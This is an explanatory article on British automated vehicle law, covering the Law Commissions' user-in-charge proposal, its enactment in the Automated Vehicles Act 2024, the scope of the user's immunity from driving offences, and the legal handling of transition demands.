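# The user-in-charge and driver immunity in British automated vehicle law

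## What is a user-in-charge, and why did the Law Commissions propose one?

A user-in-charge is, in plain terms, the person in the driving seat of a car that is driving itself. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two statutory bodies that recommend changes to the law, introduced the term in 2018 during a review of Britain's rules for automated vehicles. Parliament adopted it in Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (the 2024 Act). Once that part of the Act takes effect, a user-in-charge will commit no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light by itself. They must still hold a licence, stay sober and insure the car, and must take the wheel after a transition demand, a signal from the vehicle to take control by the end of a set period.

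The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission needed a new term because existing law assumes that a car has a driver who is watching the road. Their first consultation paper sorted a driver's obligations into six groups. The driver must be qualified, be fit to drive and avoid distraction, and is liable to compensate people for harm. The driver also faces two kinds of criminal liability, one for the driving itself, such as speeding or using a bus lane, and one for related duties, such as insurance and children's seat belts. Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty that the UK was then ratifying, a driver must also keep any activity other than driving to a minimum. Only some of these duties still make sense when a feature drives the car while the person in the seat reads email.

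It was not even clear whether someone sitting idle in a self-driving car would count as driving, because earlier cases could plausibly support either answer. In *R v MacDonagh*, reported in 1974, an English court held that the essence of driving is using the driver's controls to direct the car's movement. MacDonagh, who was disqualified from driving, had stood in the road and pushed his car with one hand on the steering wheel, and the court decided that this was not driving. Scottish judges later decided that a drunk man who had done much the same thing was driving. In *Burgoyne v Phillips*, a drunk man sat at the wheel while his car rolled thirty feet with the steering locked, and the court held that he was driving even though he had not directed the car.

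### Where assistance ends and self-driving begins

The Commissions based their answer on the dynamic driving task, a concept from SAE International, an engineering society whose terms for driving automation are used worldwide. The task is the moment-to-moment work of watching the surroundings and responding by steering, braking, accelerating, signalling and using the lights. A car with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping can steer and brake, but it may not be able to get round an emergency vehicle parked partly across the lane, so the person in the driving seat still has to watch for such hazards.

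SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, of which three matter here.

- At Level 2 the system handles steering and speed together, and the human watches the road throughout.
- At Level 3 the system performs the whole dynamic driving task, watching included. A human must be ready to step in when the system requests it, or when something on the vehicle has evidently broken.
- At Level 4 the system can bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, if nobody steps in. Safety no longer hangs on the human's response.

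People can easily misunderstand Level 2 driver assistance. On an English motorway, one motorist moved to the passenger seat while the system kept the car moving at 40 miles per hour. He was still legally the driver, and in April 2018 he pleaded guilty to dangerous driving.

*Automated Vehicles* (2022), the final report of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, recommended a legal threshold for self-driving instead of the SAE levels. Under this threshold, a regulator would authorise a feature as self-driving only if satisfied that it can drive safely and legally even when nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The SAE levels are a poor basis for deciding who has committed a crime, because SAE assigns them according to what the designer intended a feature to do and accepts that no complete set of tests could verify them.

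Monitoring here means actively watching for problems. The Law Commissions distinguished it from receptivity, which is being able to notice and respond to an alert, such as a ringing telephone. A self-driving feature may rely on its user to be receptive but not to monitor. A feature that its maker calls Level 3 can therefore still qualify as self-driving, but not if it needs its user to spot a burst tyre without an alert.

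Engineering provides no natural dividing line between driver assistance and self-driving, and the Commissions conceded that a very good assistance feature may look much like a self-driving one. They argued for a sharp legal line because people either pay attention or they do not, and it is unfair to blame someone for what they fail to notice once the law has allowed them to look away. An intermediate category, in which people could look away but were still responsible for whatever they missed, would punish them for doing what the law allowed. Respondents to the consultations added practical reasons for a sharp line: drivers over-rely on a system they believe to be self-driving, and manufacturers need a clear target, with a commercial reward for building a car that is safe without a human watching.

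I find no gap in that argument as far as fairness goes, but it puts a great deal of weight on the regulator.

Authorising a mediocre feature would free its user from blame without making anyone safer. A separate and disputed question is whether a person who has looked away can be relied on to respond to an alert.

### Three legal actors

If the person in the seat is no longer responsible for the dynamic driving task, someone else must be, so the Law Commissions divided the driver's responsibilities among three new legal actors.

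The user-in-charge keeps the duties unrelated to steering or watching the road. The authorised self-driving entity, or ASDE, is the company that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation. It can be a manufacturer, a software developer or a partnership of the two, and it must have the money to organise a recall. If the car drives in a way that would be criminal for a human driver, the regulator takes the matter up with the ASDE through measures such as compliance orders and civil penalties. The last of the three is the operator of a no-user-in-charge (NUIC) feature, a self-driving feature that needs no responsible person in the vehicle. This operator is a licensed organisation whose staff, usually in a remote centre, respond to alerts from the vehicle. Anyone on board is only a passenger.

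The need for a user-in-charge depends on the self-driving feature, not the car. One car might have a motorway feature that needs a user-in-charge and a valet parking feature that does not. A self-driving feature requires a user-in-charge unless the regulator has specifically authorised it for use without one.

### The first proposal and its reception

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a UK government unit, commissioned the review in 2018. The Commissions published consultation papers in November 2018, October 2019 and December 2020, and received 404 written responses in all, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's summary of *Automated Vehicles* (2022). The Commissions published their joint report on 26 January 2022, and the Act followed in May 2024.

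In the Law Commissions' 2018 version of the role, which later changed, a user-in-charge would take over only in planned circumstances, such as leaving a motorway, or after the car had stopped itself. The Commissions said explicitly that nobody would have to take over a moving car urgently, which distinguished the user-in-charge from the standby human at SAE Level 3. They still wanted a qualified person on board because weather and routes can change. A car that stops safely on double red lines still blocks the road, and its occupants may be tempted to drive it away even if they are unfit to drive.

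In the joint report, the Commissions stated that 79% of consultees supported the idea of a user-in-charge (110 of the 139 who answered, with 6 against and 23 choosing "other"). The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019), an analysis of the responses, shows that the question was whether every vehicle that drives itself should have a user-in-charge in a position to operate the controls, unless specifically authorised to function safely without one. Consultees were therefore being asked when a vehicle needs a user-in-charge, and the role was the one proposed in 2018. By 2022 it included taking over a moving car in response to a transition demand. The 79% is therefore weak evidence of support for the role that Parliament enacted, although most respondents to the third paper did accept that a user-in-charge could be expected to respond to a clear and timely demand.

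The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the car industry's trade body, objected that the 2018 version excluded Level 3 vehicles, and the later version moved some way towards its position. Several individuals wanted the person in the seat to stay responsible for failing to intervene. Bevan (2019), in *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, argued that the Commissions' default should be reversed, making a user-in-charge "the exception and not the rule".

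### The definition, element by element

Recommendation 39 of the joint report defines a user-in-charge as an individual who is inside the vehicle and in position to operate the driving controls while a self-driving feature that requires a user-in-charge is engaged.

"An individual" means a human being, so neither a company nor software can fill the role. "In position to operate the driving controls" means, for now, sitting in the driving seat. The Commissions avoided referring to a driving seat because future cars may not have a conventional one, and a joystick might replace the steering wheel.

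The requirement that a user-in-charge be "in a vehicle" caused the most difficulty. Some respondents to the first paper wanted to allow remote users-in-charge. Transport for London (TfL) worried that one person supervising several vehicles might have to take control of more than one at once. The Commissions concluded that a remote centre needs reliable connections, training and sensible workloads, which only an organisation can provide, so they assigned remote supervision to the NUIC operator.

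The Law Commissions at first suggested, in their third consultation paper, that a user-in-charge could be outside the vehicle if they remained in direct sight of it, perhaps while it parked itself. Of the 79 respondents, 37 agreed, 38 chose "other" and only 4 disagreed, but some raised serious objections. The law firm Burges Salmon pointed out that a driver needs to see along the vehicle's path, which is different from seeing the vehicle. The Faculty of Advocates, the body of Scottish barristers, was not convinced that a bystander could regain enough control. The motor manufacturers could not think of a feature that would need the rule, because a person using remote-control parking is still the driver and automated valet parking does not need anyone in sight.

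The Commissions dropped the idea because they thought someone who has got out of a car is likely to turn away and do something else, and a signal on a mobile phone cannot replace the full set of warnings inside the vehicle. They did imagine a refuse truck moving slowly beside a worker who empties bins and responds to its alerts, but they would put that arrangement under a licensed operator too.

Finally, the feature must be "engaged". Under Recommendation 39, it is engaged from when someone switches it on until an individual takes control, a transition period ends, or the vehicle has stopped and the trip is over. Engagement is a legal state that continues even if the system fails. If the car then rolls away down a hill, the person in the seat is not to blame.

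Section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* closely follows the Law Commissions' proposal. An individual is a user-in-charge if the vehicle has an authorised user-in-charge feature, the feature is engaged, and the individual is in the vehicle and in position to control it "but is not controlling it". The Commissions had included that last requirement in their definition of "engaged". The Act has no general list of events that end engagement, and leaves each authorisation to specify them. Under the Commissions' scheme, a person who ignores a transition demand stops being a user-in-charge when the transition period ends. Under the Act, the person loses the immunity at that point, whether or not they are still a user-in-charge.

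The 2018 proposal was that a user-in-charge "would not be a driver" in civil or criminal law while the system was engaged. Section 49 of the Act instead treats the user-in-charge as the driver for the purposes of every enactment, and section 47 then removes the user-in-charge's liability for how the vehicle is driven.

### The position in December 2026

The user-in-charge rules, in sections 46 to 52 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, do not yet protect anyone because they are not in force. The Act's explanatory notes record that only Part 7, which contains general provisions, took effect when the Act was passed. Ministers have been bringing the rest into force in stages. Two sections on tampering and vehicle software began on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of Part 5, which creates permits for automated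 passenger services, began on 15 May, and restrictions on marketing terms will follow on 7 January 2027, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports. Neither set of commencement regulations covered the user-in-charge rules. In June 2025 the Department for Transport gave the second half of 2027 as its target for implementing the full Act.

There is also no authorised car to which those rules could apply. The safety principles that will guide authorisation were still in draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

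On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in robotaxis that drive by software with a person in the driving seat. That person is not a user-in-charge. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the controls, remain ready to intervene and stay legally responsible for the whole journey. A Bloomberg journalist who took a ride described hands hovering over the steering wheel. If the software runs a red light, the safety driver is legally responsible, whereas a user-in-charge in an authorised car would not be and could lawfully have been looking elsewhere.

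The permit scheme that opened in May also differs because it allows services with no safety driver. No operator in London had completed even the scheme's first stage when Popa wrote. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe.

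## What is the user-in-charge immune from, and what must they still answer for?

The immunity covers only how the car drives. In Recommendation 44 of their joint report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed that a user-in-charge should not be liable for any criminal offence or civil penalty that arises from dynamic driving while a self-driving feature is engaged. Parliament enacted this as section 47 of the Act, under which the user-in-charge at the time commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". Conduct that would attract a penalty charge, such as straying into a bus lane, counts as an offence for this purpose. The immunity also covers some offences just after a handover, but it ends if the user-in-charge fails to take control before a transition demand expires.

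The immunity extends to the most serious driving offences. Section 54 applies it to all the offences in sections 1 to 3A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, Britain's main statute on driving offences. These are dangerous driving, careless driving, and causing death or serious injury by driving. A few of them, such as causing death while disqualified, depend on the driver's status rather than on how the car moved. A disqualified user-in-charge whose car kills a pedestrian would therefore answer for driving while disqualified, but not for the death.

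Most people who responded to the Commissions supported the immunity. It would be unfair to blame someone who is not in control, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft pointed out that users who feared prosecution would feel obliged to watch the road, which would defeat the purpose of the technology. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) explain that many traffic offences are strict liability, meaning that a court can convict without proof of fault. Without an immunity, a user-in-charge could therefore be guilty of speeding simply because the car sped.

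The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), an analysis of the responses, includes some of the doubts. The Motorcycle Action Group, which represents riders, held that anyone with a duty to oversee the vehicle is its responsible operator. Kennedys, a law firm, accepted the immunity in general but wanted people to remain liable if they unreasonably failed to take over after a "catastrophic failure" of the system. Parliament made no such exception. The immunity also covers people who were paying attention, so it would protect someone who watched the car drift towards a barrier and did nothing. This is a real drawback of the rule, although punishing only those who were paying attention would give people a reason not to watch.

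### From two lists to one phrase

The Commissions treat an offence as arising from dynamic driving if it breaches a duty to watch the surroundings and respond with the controls. Speeding and careless driving clearly qualify. After a collision, the duty to stop is dynamic because it requires watching and braking, but the duties to exchange details and report to the police are not. The same distinction applies to route choices, so the user-in-charge does not answer for the lane the car takes or for a wrong turn up a one-way street, but does answer for larger choices such as entering a toll road or taking dangerous goods through a tunnel that bans them.

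Applying this distinction to existing offences is harder, because lawmakers have added driving offences piecemeal over some 90 years. The duty to see that children wear seatbelts falls only on drivers, although it has nothing to do with steering, while the ban on stopping on a motorway carriageway applies to everyone who uses the motorway. The Commissions therefore suggested a general principle with two non-exhaustive lists, one of dynamic and one of non-dynamic offences, and a power to amend the lists. They saw merit in the brevity of the French rules of April 2021, which refer only to offences resulting from a manoeuvre of the vehicle, but doubted that this phrase would tell users enough.

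Parliament's version is closer to the French one. Parliament gave only two examples to clarify the phrase "the way in which a vehicle is driven", which includes the use of signals and lighting and excludes the condition or qualifications of the driver. The Department for Transport explained that there are too many traffic offences for an exhaustive list, and that the courts will have to settle any cases the legislation leaves unclear. The Commissions had not asked for an exhaustive list, so this explanation does little to answer them.

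Section 50 allows ministers to change or clarify, by regulation, how existing traffic law applies to a user-in-charge. They could use it to produce something like the Commissions' lists, though the wording would also let them narrow the immunity for a particular offence. The power covers only laws made by the end of the parliamentary session in which the Act was passed. Courts must read later laws as subject to the immunity unless a contrary intention is clear.

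Until ministers use the power, some cases are unsettled. The Commissions would have held the user-in-charge responsible for taking a prohibited vehicle onto a motorway. Section 48(4) of the Act makes an express exception for unpaid tolls and charges, but the Act has none for being on a forbidden road. A defendant could argue that entering a road is part of the way in which a vehicle is driven, because Parliament would not otherwise have needed the exception for tolls.

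### Switching on in the wrong conditions, and tampering

French law protects the driver only if they complied with the system's terms of use when engaging it. DAC Beachcroft and the accountancy firm KPMG wanted a similar limit in Britain for users who switch a feature on where it cannot drive itself. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission rejected this. They argued that manufacturers might write long, complicated terms and would have an incentive to keep adding to them, because each new term would shift some of the blame to the user. A clause might forbid use in heavy rain and leave the user to decide whether the rain was heavy or moderate. The Commissions preferred safety by design, meaning that nobody should be able to switch the feature on if the rain is too heavy for it.

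Recommendation 44 would remove the immunity from a user who overrides or alters the system to engage it when it is not designed to function, or who deliberately interferes with how it works once it is running. Such a user might put a weight on the driving seat so that the car registers a person there, blow a hairdryer at a temperature sensor so that a feature designed not to work in freezing weather stays available, or install rogue software.

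Section 48(5) and (6) of *Criminal liability for vehicle use* is narrower. The user-in-charge loses the immunity only if deliberate interference with the vehicle's equipment caused the feature to be engaged outside its authorised locations and circumstances. The hairdryer is a clear case if the authorisation excludes freezing weather. The person who uses the seat weight lacks immunity for a different reason. Once they have climbed into the back, they are no longer in position to control the car, so they are not a user-in-charge.

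The gap concerns rogue software. Suppose an owner installs code that makes the car ignore speed limits, then engages the feature on a motorway where it is authorised. Read literally, the exception does not apply because the feature is authorised there, so the owner commits no speeding offence. Prosecutors would need another charge, such as using the car in a dangerous state. In England and Wales they might also charge dangerous interference with a vehicle. Section 54 adds a maximum of 14 years in prison for that offence if the interference makes an automated vehicle commit a traffic infraction that kills or seriously injures someone. The Act is wider than the recommendation in one respect, since it also covers a user who knows that somebody else did the tampering.

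### The duties that remain

Most of the remaining duties follow from section 49, which treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The user-in-charge must therefore meet all the legal duties of a driver, unless the immunity applies. The section also makes clear that being treated as the driver does not mean being treated as the cause of what the car did by itself.

In Recommendation 40, the Commissions had recommended seven new offences for unqualified or unfit users-in-charge, including acting without a licence, while disqualified, with uncorrected defective eyesight or over the alcohol limit. Section 49 made these unnecessary, because the existing offences for drivers will apply to them.

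Recommendation 45 listed the duties that have nothing to do with dynamic driving. With one point that the car industry raised, they are:

- The user-in-charge must have insurance and keep the car roadworthy, which includes installing safety-critical software updates. The Commissions hoped that cars would come to detect such problems themselves, and wanted ministers to be able to move some of this duty to the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE).
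- After a collision, they must exchange details and, in some circumstances, report to the police. Under *Harding v Price*, a case from 1948, a person who did not know of the collision is not guilty, but must prove it. Noticing a dent within 24 hours counts as knowing.
- They must make sure that child passengers wear seatbelts and that any load is secure and within the weight limit.
- They must check whether the route involves a toll or a charge, such as London's congestion charge, and pay it.
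- If a small fire starts inside the car, they should respond as any passenger would. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders raised this example, and the Commissions agreed because dealing with a fire is not part of driving.

A car may park itself in a bad place with its user still on board. The Commissions would have made the user responsible once the car signalled the end of the trip, or once the user switched off the feature or the engine, or got out. Under section 48(3), the user loses immunity for the parking only by voluntarily leaving the vehicle where it stands. If a car parks itself on double yellow lines, the user can stay in the driving seat with the feature engaged without being liable, but must check the lines before walking away.

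Parliament did not enact Recommendation 41, which proposed a general offence of causing or permitting an unfit person to be a user-in-charge, for example by helping a drunk friend into the driving seat and turning the feature on. Two law firms had feared that the offence would cover a passenger who merely accepted a lift. The Commissions replied that only someone who can forbid the use of the car, such as its owner or an employer, can "permit" it. Prosecutors can still use the existing offence of letting someone drive without a licence. If the person is drunk, they would have to rely on the general law of aiding and abetting, as in *Valentine v Mackie* (1980), where a Scottish court convicted a car owner who let a learner who was over the limit drive.

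Recommendation 42 covered groups who all sit in the passenger seats so that none of them is responsible. It would have made being carried in this way an offence for anyone who knew, or ought to have known, that the car needed a user-in-charge and did not have one. Section 53 instead makes it an offence to use a vehicle, or to cause or permit another person to use it, with nobody in position to control it. For cars on the road, the only exempt journeys are those that a licensed operator oversees with an authorised no-user-in-charge feature engaged. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to five if the vehicle seriously injures someone and life if it kills someone. It is less clear that a passenger who just goes along with the plan "uses" the car. Anyone the offence does cover must prove their own ignorance, whereas the Commissions would have left the prosecution to prove knowledge.

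A user-in-charge also cannot escape the remaining duties by changing seats. Under section 49(3), they still count as the driver until someone else takes over the role or the feature is disengaged, but they lose the immunity for what the car does after they move.

Recommendation 43 would let learner drivers act as users-in-charge beside an approved instructor in a car with dual controls. This needed no new Act, because ministers already set the conditions of provisional licences. Zurich Insurance objected that a situation beyond the system's abilities would probably be beyond a learner too. Aviva, another insurer, pointed out that new drivers would otherwise try the technology alone the day after passing their test.

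### Phones, screens and sleep

The Commissions wanted the Highway Code, the official guide to road rules, to include guidance on what a user-in-charge may do, with a standard list for each type of feature. They thought the public would be confused if every manufacturer wrote its own list. But breaching the Code is not in itself a crime, so Recommendation 4 proposed that three activities should at first be offences: using a handheld phone, watching a screen that does not cut out at the start of a transition demand, and sleeping.

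Section 49 is enough for phones, because the existing ban applies to drivers. Screens are more awkward. The regulations also prohibit a driver from being able to see a screen that shows anything unrelated to driving or navigation, and checking email on a built-in screen is one of the attractions of these cars. The Commissions expected ministers to amend that rule. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), says that a user-in-charge will be able to use a built-in screen because it will switch off when the car issues a transition demand. It also asks whether to lift any of the other prohibitions.

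The ban on sleeping has a weaker basis. The Department for Transport maintains that a user-in-charge must be awake, but sections 46 to 56 contain no offence of sleeping, and treating the person as a driver does not create one. In *Alexander v Dunn*, a Scottish case reported in 2016, a driver who fell asleep at the wheel was convicted of dangerous driving, an offence a user-in-charge cannot commit. A court might decide that a sleeping person is not "in position to exercise control" of the car and so is not a user-in-charge. The Commissions' simpler solution was to ban sleeping in regulations made under existing powers. Without such a ban, the rule depends on how a court reads the quoted phrase.

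### An unsafe load

Suppose someone ties a ladder to the roof of their car with a fraying rope, drives to a motorway and engages the self-driving feature. Ten miles later the ladder slides off and kills a motorcyclist.

The driver of a conventional car in an obviously unsafe condition could face a charge of causing death by dangerous driving if someone is killed as a result, however well they drove. In *R v Crossman*, reported in 1986, a man set off with an insecure load on his trailer. The load fell and killed a pedestrian, and he was convicted of causing death by reckless driving, as the offence then was. Under the Road Traffic Act, driving a vehicle now counts as dangerous if it would be obvious to a competent and careful driver that the vehicle's condition, including its load, made it unsafe to drive.

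The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought that a user-in-charge who did the same thing deserved the same punishment, but for an offence with a different name. They wanted to tell users plainly that nobody could prosecute them for dangerous driving while the car drove itself. But without that charge, only the minor offence of using a vehicle in a dangerous condition would remain. For an ordinary car, this carries at most a £2,500 fine and three penalty points, and the offence has no more serious version for cases where someone dies.

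Section 54 fills the gap with a new offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state. A user-in-charge commits it if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the feature was engaged. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five years if the vehicle's dangerous state causes serious injury and life if it causes death. The ladder's owner would be immune from a charge of causing death by dangerous driving but could go to prison for life under the new offence.

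If the rope was sound when the journey began and snapped an hour later, the user-in-charge has not committed the new offence by failing to notice, because they have no legal duty to monitor the vehicle. The minor offence could still apply, since it does not require the danger to be obvious. If the rope would have held in normal driving but the car braked violently for no reason, the fault is in the driving and the user-in-charge is not to blame for it.

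### Who answers for the driving

The ASDE then has to answer to the regulator. Under section 6 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, it is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. If the car commits a traffic infraction, ministers may vary, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation without the ASDE's agreement. They can also impose fines and compliance notices, as well as redress notices that can require the ASDE to make good the harm. France shifts liability more directly, by making the manufacturer liable for the fine for the car's manoeuvre.

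British prosecutors can charge an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) with misleading regulators about safety or ignoring a statutory notice, but not with bad driving, because no such offence applies to companies. A self-driving car could therefore kill someone through bad driving alone without anyone being guilty of a crime, unless the facts support a charge such as corporate manslaughter.

Compensation is a separate matter and comes first from the insurer. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, insurers are directly liable for losses people suffer in an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer may pay less if the claimant was partly at fault and may recover its money from whoever was responsible, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. These provisions have been in force since April 2021.

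The 2018 Act is stricter with users in one respect, because an insurer need not compensate a person for an accident wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car begin to drive itself when this was not appropriate. The Commissions refused to make users liable to prosecution for misjudging the weather, but users who misjudge it could still have to bear the cost of their own injuries.

Section 51(4) and (5) also preserves the immunity, with its exceptions, for a user-in-charge who relies on an authorisation that has changed and could not reasonably be expected to know of the change. Without this protection, a person reading in the driving seat could suddenly become an ordinary driver who was not watching the road, because a suspension or withdrawal can take effect as soon as ministers issue notice to the ASDE. Ministers must also set authorisation requirements designed to reduce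 such unknowing use. In December 2025 the Department for Transport was still asking how users should learn of a change.

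## What happens when the car asks the human to take over?

A car that can drive itself only on motorways must hand back the driving by the time it leaves the motorway, or sooner if something like a flood forces it to. It issues a transition demand and keeps driving for the transition period. If the user-in-charge has not taken control by the end of that period, the car must handle the situation without them. Who is liable for an offence depends on when in this sequence the offence happens.

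### The signal and the time to respond

In Recommendation 2 of their joint report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission set three conditions for any self-driving feature that relies on transition demands. The car must give clear signals that reach more than one sense. It must allow the user-in-charge enough time to regain awareness of the situation before the transition period ends. If nobody takes over, it must do enough to reduce the risk of injury or damage.

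The Commissions wanted the car's request to use more than sound, largely because of deaf drivers. Hearing impairments affect about one person in six and do not stop anyone from driving a car, so an alarm alone would exclude people who can drive today. A vibration would reach someone who cannot hear and is not looking at the dashboard.

The Commissions did not set a length for the transition period because they had no reliable evidence on which to base one. UN Regulation 157 sets a minimum of ten seconds for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a motorway lane. The Commissions treated this as the minimum for those systems only. In general, they expected the ASDE to justify its chosen period in a safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe), which the regulator would evaluate. The ASDE would also have to disclose data on how likely users are to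 miss a demand.

The Commissions said that if nobody responds, the car should at least come to a controlled stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. A substantial minority of consultees wanted the car to reach a safe place out of traffic by itself.

Recommendation 2 also rules out features that need the user to react to outside events when the car has not issued a transition demand. In Germany, by contrast, the user must take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the system can no longer be used, and in France the user must immediately take control to let an emergency vehicle pass. The Commissions had "grave reservations" about such rules. Someone who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren, and a list of events for the user to notice could become a list of things the software cannot handle.

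Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* turns most of this into a duty on ministers. If a feature has to be able to issue transition demands, they must set authorisation requirements designed to ensure that:

- anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, with particular regard to people with disabilities;
- the transition period is long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it;
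- the car continues to drive itself safely and legally throughout the period;
- the car gives a further alert at the end of the period;
- the car deals safely with the situation if the user has not taken control by then.

Ministers need to secure these things only as far as they consider reasonably practicable. The duty to keep driving legally and the final alert go beyond the three conditions in Recommendation 2. It is not clear how useful the final alert will be, because the Department for Transport describes it inconsistently in the *Explanatory Notes* (2024). In one place it tells users that their immunity is about to end, and in another it tells them that the period has ended. Only a warning before the period ends would give users a last chance to respond.

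### Taking control by accident

Someone who takes control of the car becomes an ordinary driver. A person who knocks the steering wheel while reaching for a bag could therefore face serious legal consequences, even if they did not mean to start driving.

Recommendation 5 therefore called for safeguards against unwitting takeovers, both in British vehicle approval and in the international rules made through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, an insurer-funded vehicle safety centre, had proposed an "offer and confirm" procedure in which the car offers control and the person confirms that they are taking it. The Commissions suggested that a car could also check where the person is looking, or ignore pressure on the steering wheel too light to be deliberate.

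Section 7 does not require any of these safeguards. Ministers could add them through authorisation requirements, vehicle approval or the terms on disengagement in each authorisation.

### Ten seconds at 70 miles per hour

At 70 miles per hour, a car travels 31.3 metres every second. If the transition period were ten seconds, for example, the car would travel about 313 metres before the period ended.

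Suppose the car detects roadworks that its feature cannot handle. It sounds an alarm, vibrates the seat and switches off the built-in screen on which the user was reading email. If the user takes the wheel after six seconds, the car has travelled 188 metres. If the user does nothing, the car gives its final alert at ten seconds and starts to slow down. Braking at two metres per second squared (another assumed figure), it takes about 16 more seconds and 245 metres to stop, nearly 560 metres from where the alarm began.

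| When the offence happens | Distance since the signal | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | None | The ASDE, to the regulator |
| During the ten seconds, with the car still driving itself | Up to 313 m | The ASDE, to the regulator |
| Just after the user takes over at six seconds | From 188 m | The user, except for an offence that the car's earlier driving caused and that does not also result from poor driving by the user |
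| After ten seconds with no response | From 313 m | The user, unless the car breaks its requirements for handling a missed demand |

A user who ignores the alarm for nine seconds and takes over in the tenth commits no offence by waiting, and is not liable if the car breaks the speed limit during those nine seconds.

### If nobody takes over

The Commissions considered a car whose authorised response to a missed demand is to stop in a live motorway lane. They thought the user-in-charge would be guilty of stopping unnecessarily on the motorway. Stopping there could also be careless or, possibly, dangerous driving.

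Missing a transition demand would not be an offence in itself. Under Recommendation 48, the user would acquire a driver's legal responsibilities when the transition period ended, and any penalty would depend on what happened next. If the car parked safely and legally at the side of the road, the user would face no penalty. The Commissions expected missed demands to matter less as cars became better at dealing with them.

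Under section 48(1), the user-in-charge loses immunity for acts that take place after the car has issued a transition demand that meets its authorisation requirements and the transition period has ended. If the car was required to vibrate the seat but only flashed a light, the demand was not valid and the user keeps the immunity.

Under section 48(2), a user who misses the demand still keeps the immunity if the offence results from the car breaching its requirements for dealing safely with a user who has not taken over. For example, the user is protected if the car is required to pull onto the hard shoulder when it can, but stops in the middle lane even though the hard shoulder is empty. If the regulator has accepted a stop in lane, however, the car has done what it was authorised to do and the user can be prosecuted, so more lenient requirements for the company increase the user's liability.

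Losing the immunity does not automatically make someone guilty, because the prosecution still has to prove an offence. Section 49(2)(b) complicates that proof by not attributing to the user-in-charge anything the car did that they did not in fact bring about.

For careless driving, this may not matter much, because prosecutors could rely on the person having sat at the controls and ignored an alarm. Speeding is a harder case. If the car enters a 50 mph zone one second after the transition period ends, still travelling at 70 mph, a defence lawyer could argue that the user did not bring about that speed because they did not choose it. A prosecutor would reply that the user brought it about by failing to take control.

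The Commissions clearly intended the user to be liable for anything the car did after the period ended. The *Explanatory Notes* also support the prosecutor, since they describe the driver as responsible for the outcome of not taking back control, but they do not discuss section 49(2)(b). A court would probably hold that someone who ignored a valid demand brought about the stop that followed. It might be less willing to blame them if the software had misread a speed limit sign, an error unrelated to the missed demand.

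If the authorisation provides that the feature disengages when the transition period ends, the person would then no longer be a user-in-charge, so section 49 would not apply. The court would have to rely on the older cases on whether someone sitting idle at the wheel is driving. *Burgoyne v Phillips*, the case of the drunk man in the rolling car, suggests that they are.

### After the human takes over

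A user who takes control must drive with due care and obey the rules of the road, but they may have to deal with a problem the car created. The Commissions gave the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street. The user takes over and is immediately driving in the wrong direction, which is an offence even if nobody is hurt.

The Commissions' third consultation paper proposed a defence for a driver in this position if, given what the car had done, a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". Of the 71 people and organisations that answered, 54 agreed, 14 chose "other" and 3 disagreed. Several thought the test too strict. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, pointed out that even a careful driver does not always drive equally well. Connected Places Catapult and CertiCAV described someone who looks up from another activity,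 sees that a crash is imminent and grabs the wheel. A fully engaged driver might have avoided the crash, but punishing this person would probably not deter anyone or improve safety.

The Commissions accepted these objections. Under Recommendation 47, the test is whether the person's driving fell below the standard reasonably expected of a competent and careful driver in the circumstances. Those circumstances can include having had only a second or two to understand what was happening.

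Section 47(3) of *Criminal liability for vehicle use* adopts this standard within a different rule. Recommendation 47 covered any driving offence in the period immediately after a handover. The Act has no such time limit, but the offence must result from something the car did while the person was its user-in-charge, and must not also result from the person's own substandard driving afterwards. In the one-way street example, the driver is protected if they stop and turn round as soon as it is safe, but not if they carry on to the far end because it is quicker.

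The Department for Transport still uses the older wording in both the Explanatory Notes and its later call for evidence, describing the protection as covering offences that careful and competent driving "could not have avoided". That wording is stricter than section 47(3), which a court would have to apply.

### A conflict between two sections

Sections 47(3) and 48(1) do not fit together well. Suppose the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and issues a transition demand with a ten-second period. The user takes over after six seconds but is still facing the wrong way, looking for somewhere to turn, two seconds after the period would have ended. Section 47(3) appears to protect them, but section 48(1), read literally, removes that protection because the car has issued a valid demand and the period has ended.

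The result would be perverse, because someone who responded promptly would lose their protection when the ten seconds were up, while someone who took over without any demand would keep it. The wording of section 48 gives this reading some support. Its rule on tampering distinguishes offences during self-driving from offences after a handover, but section 48(1) does not.

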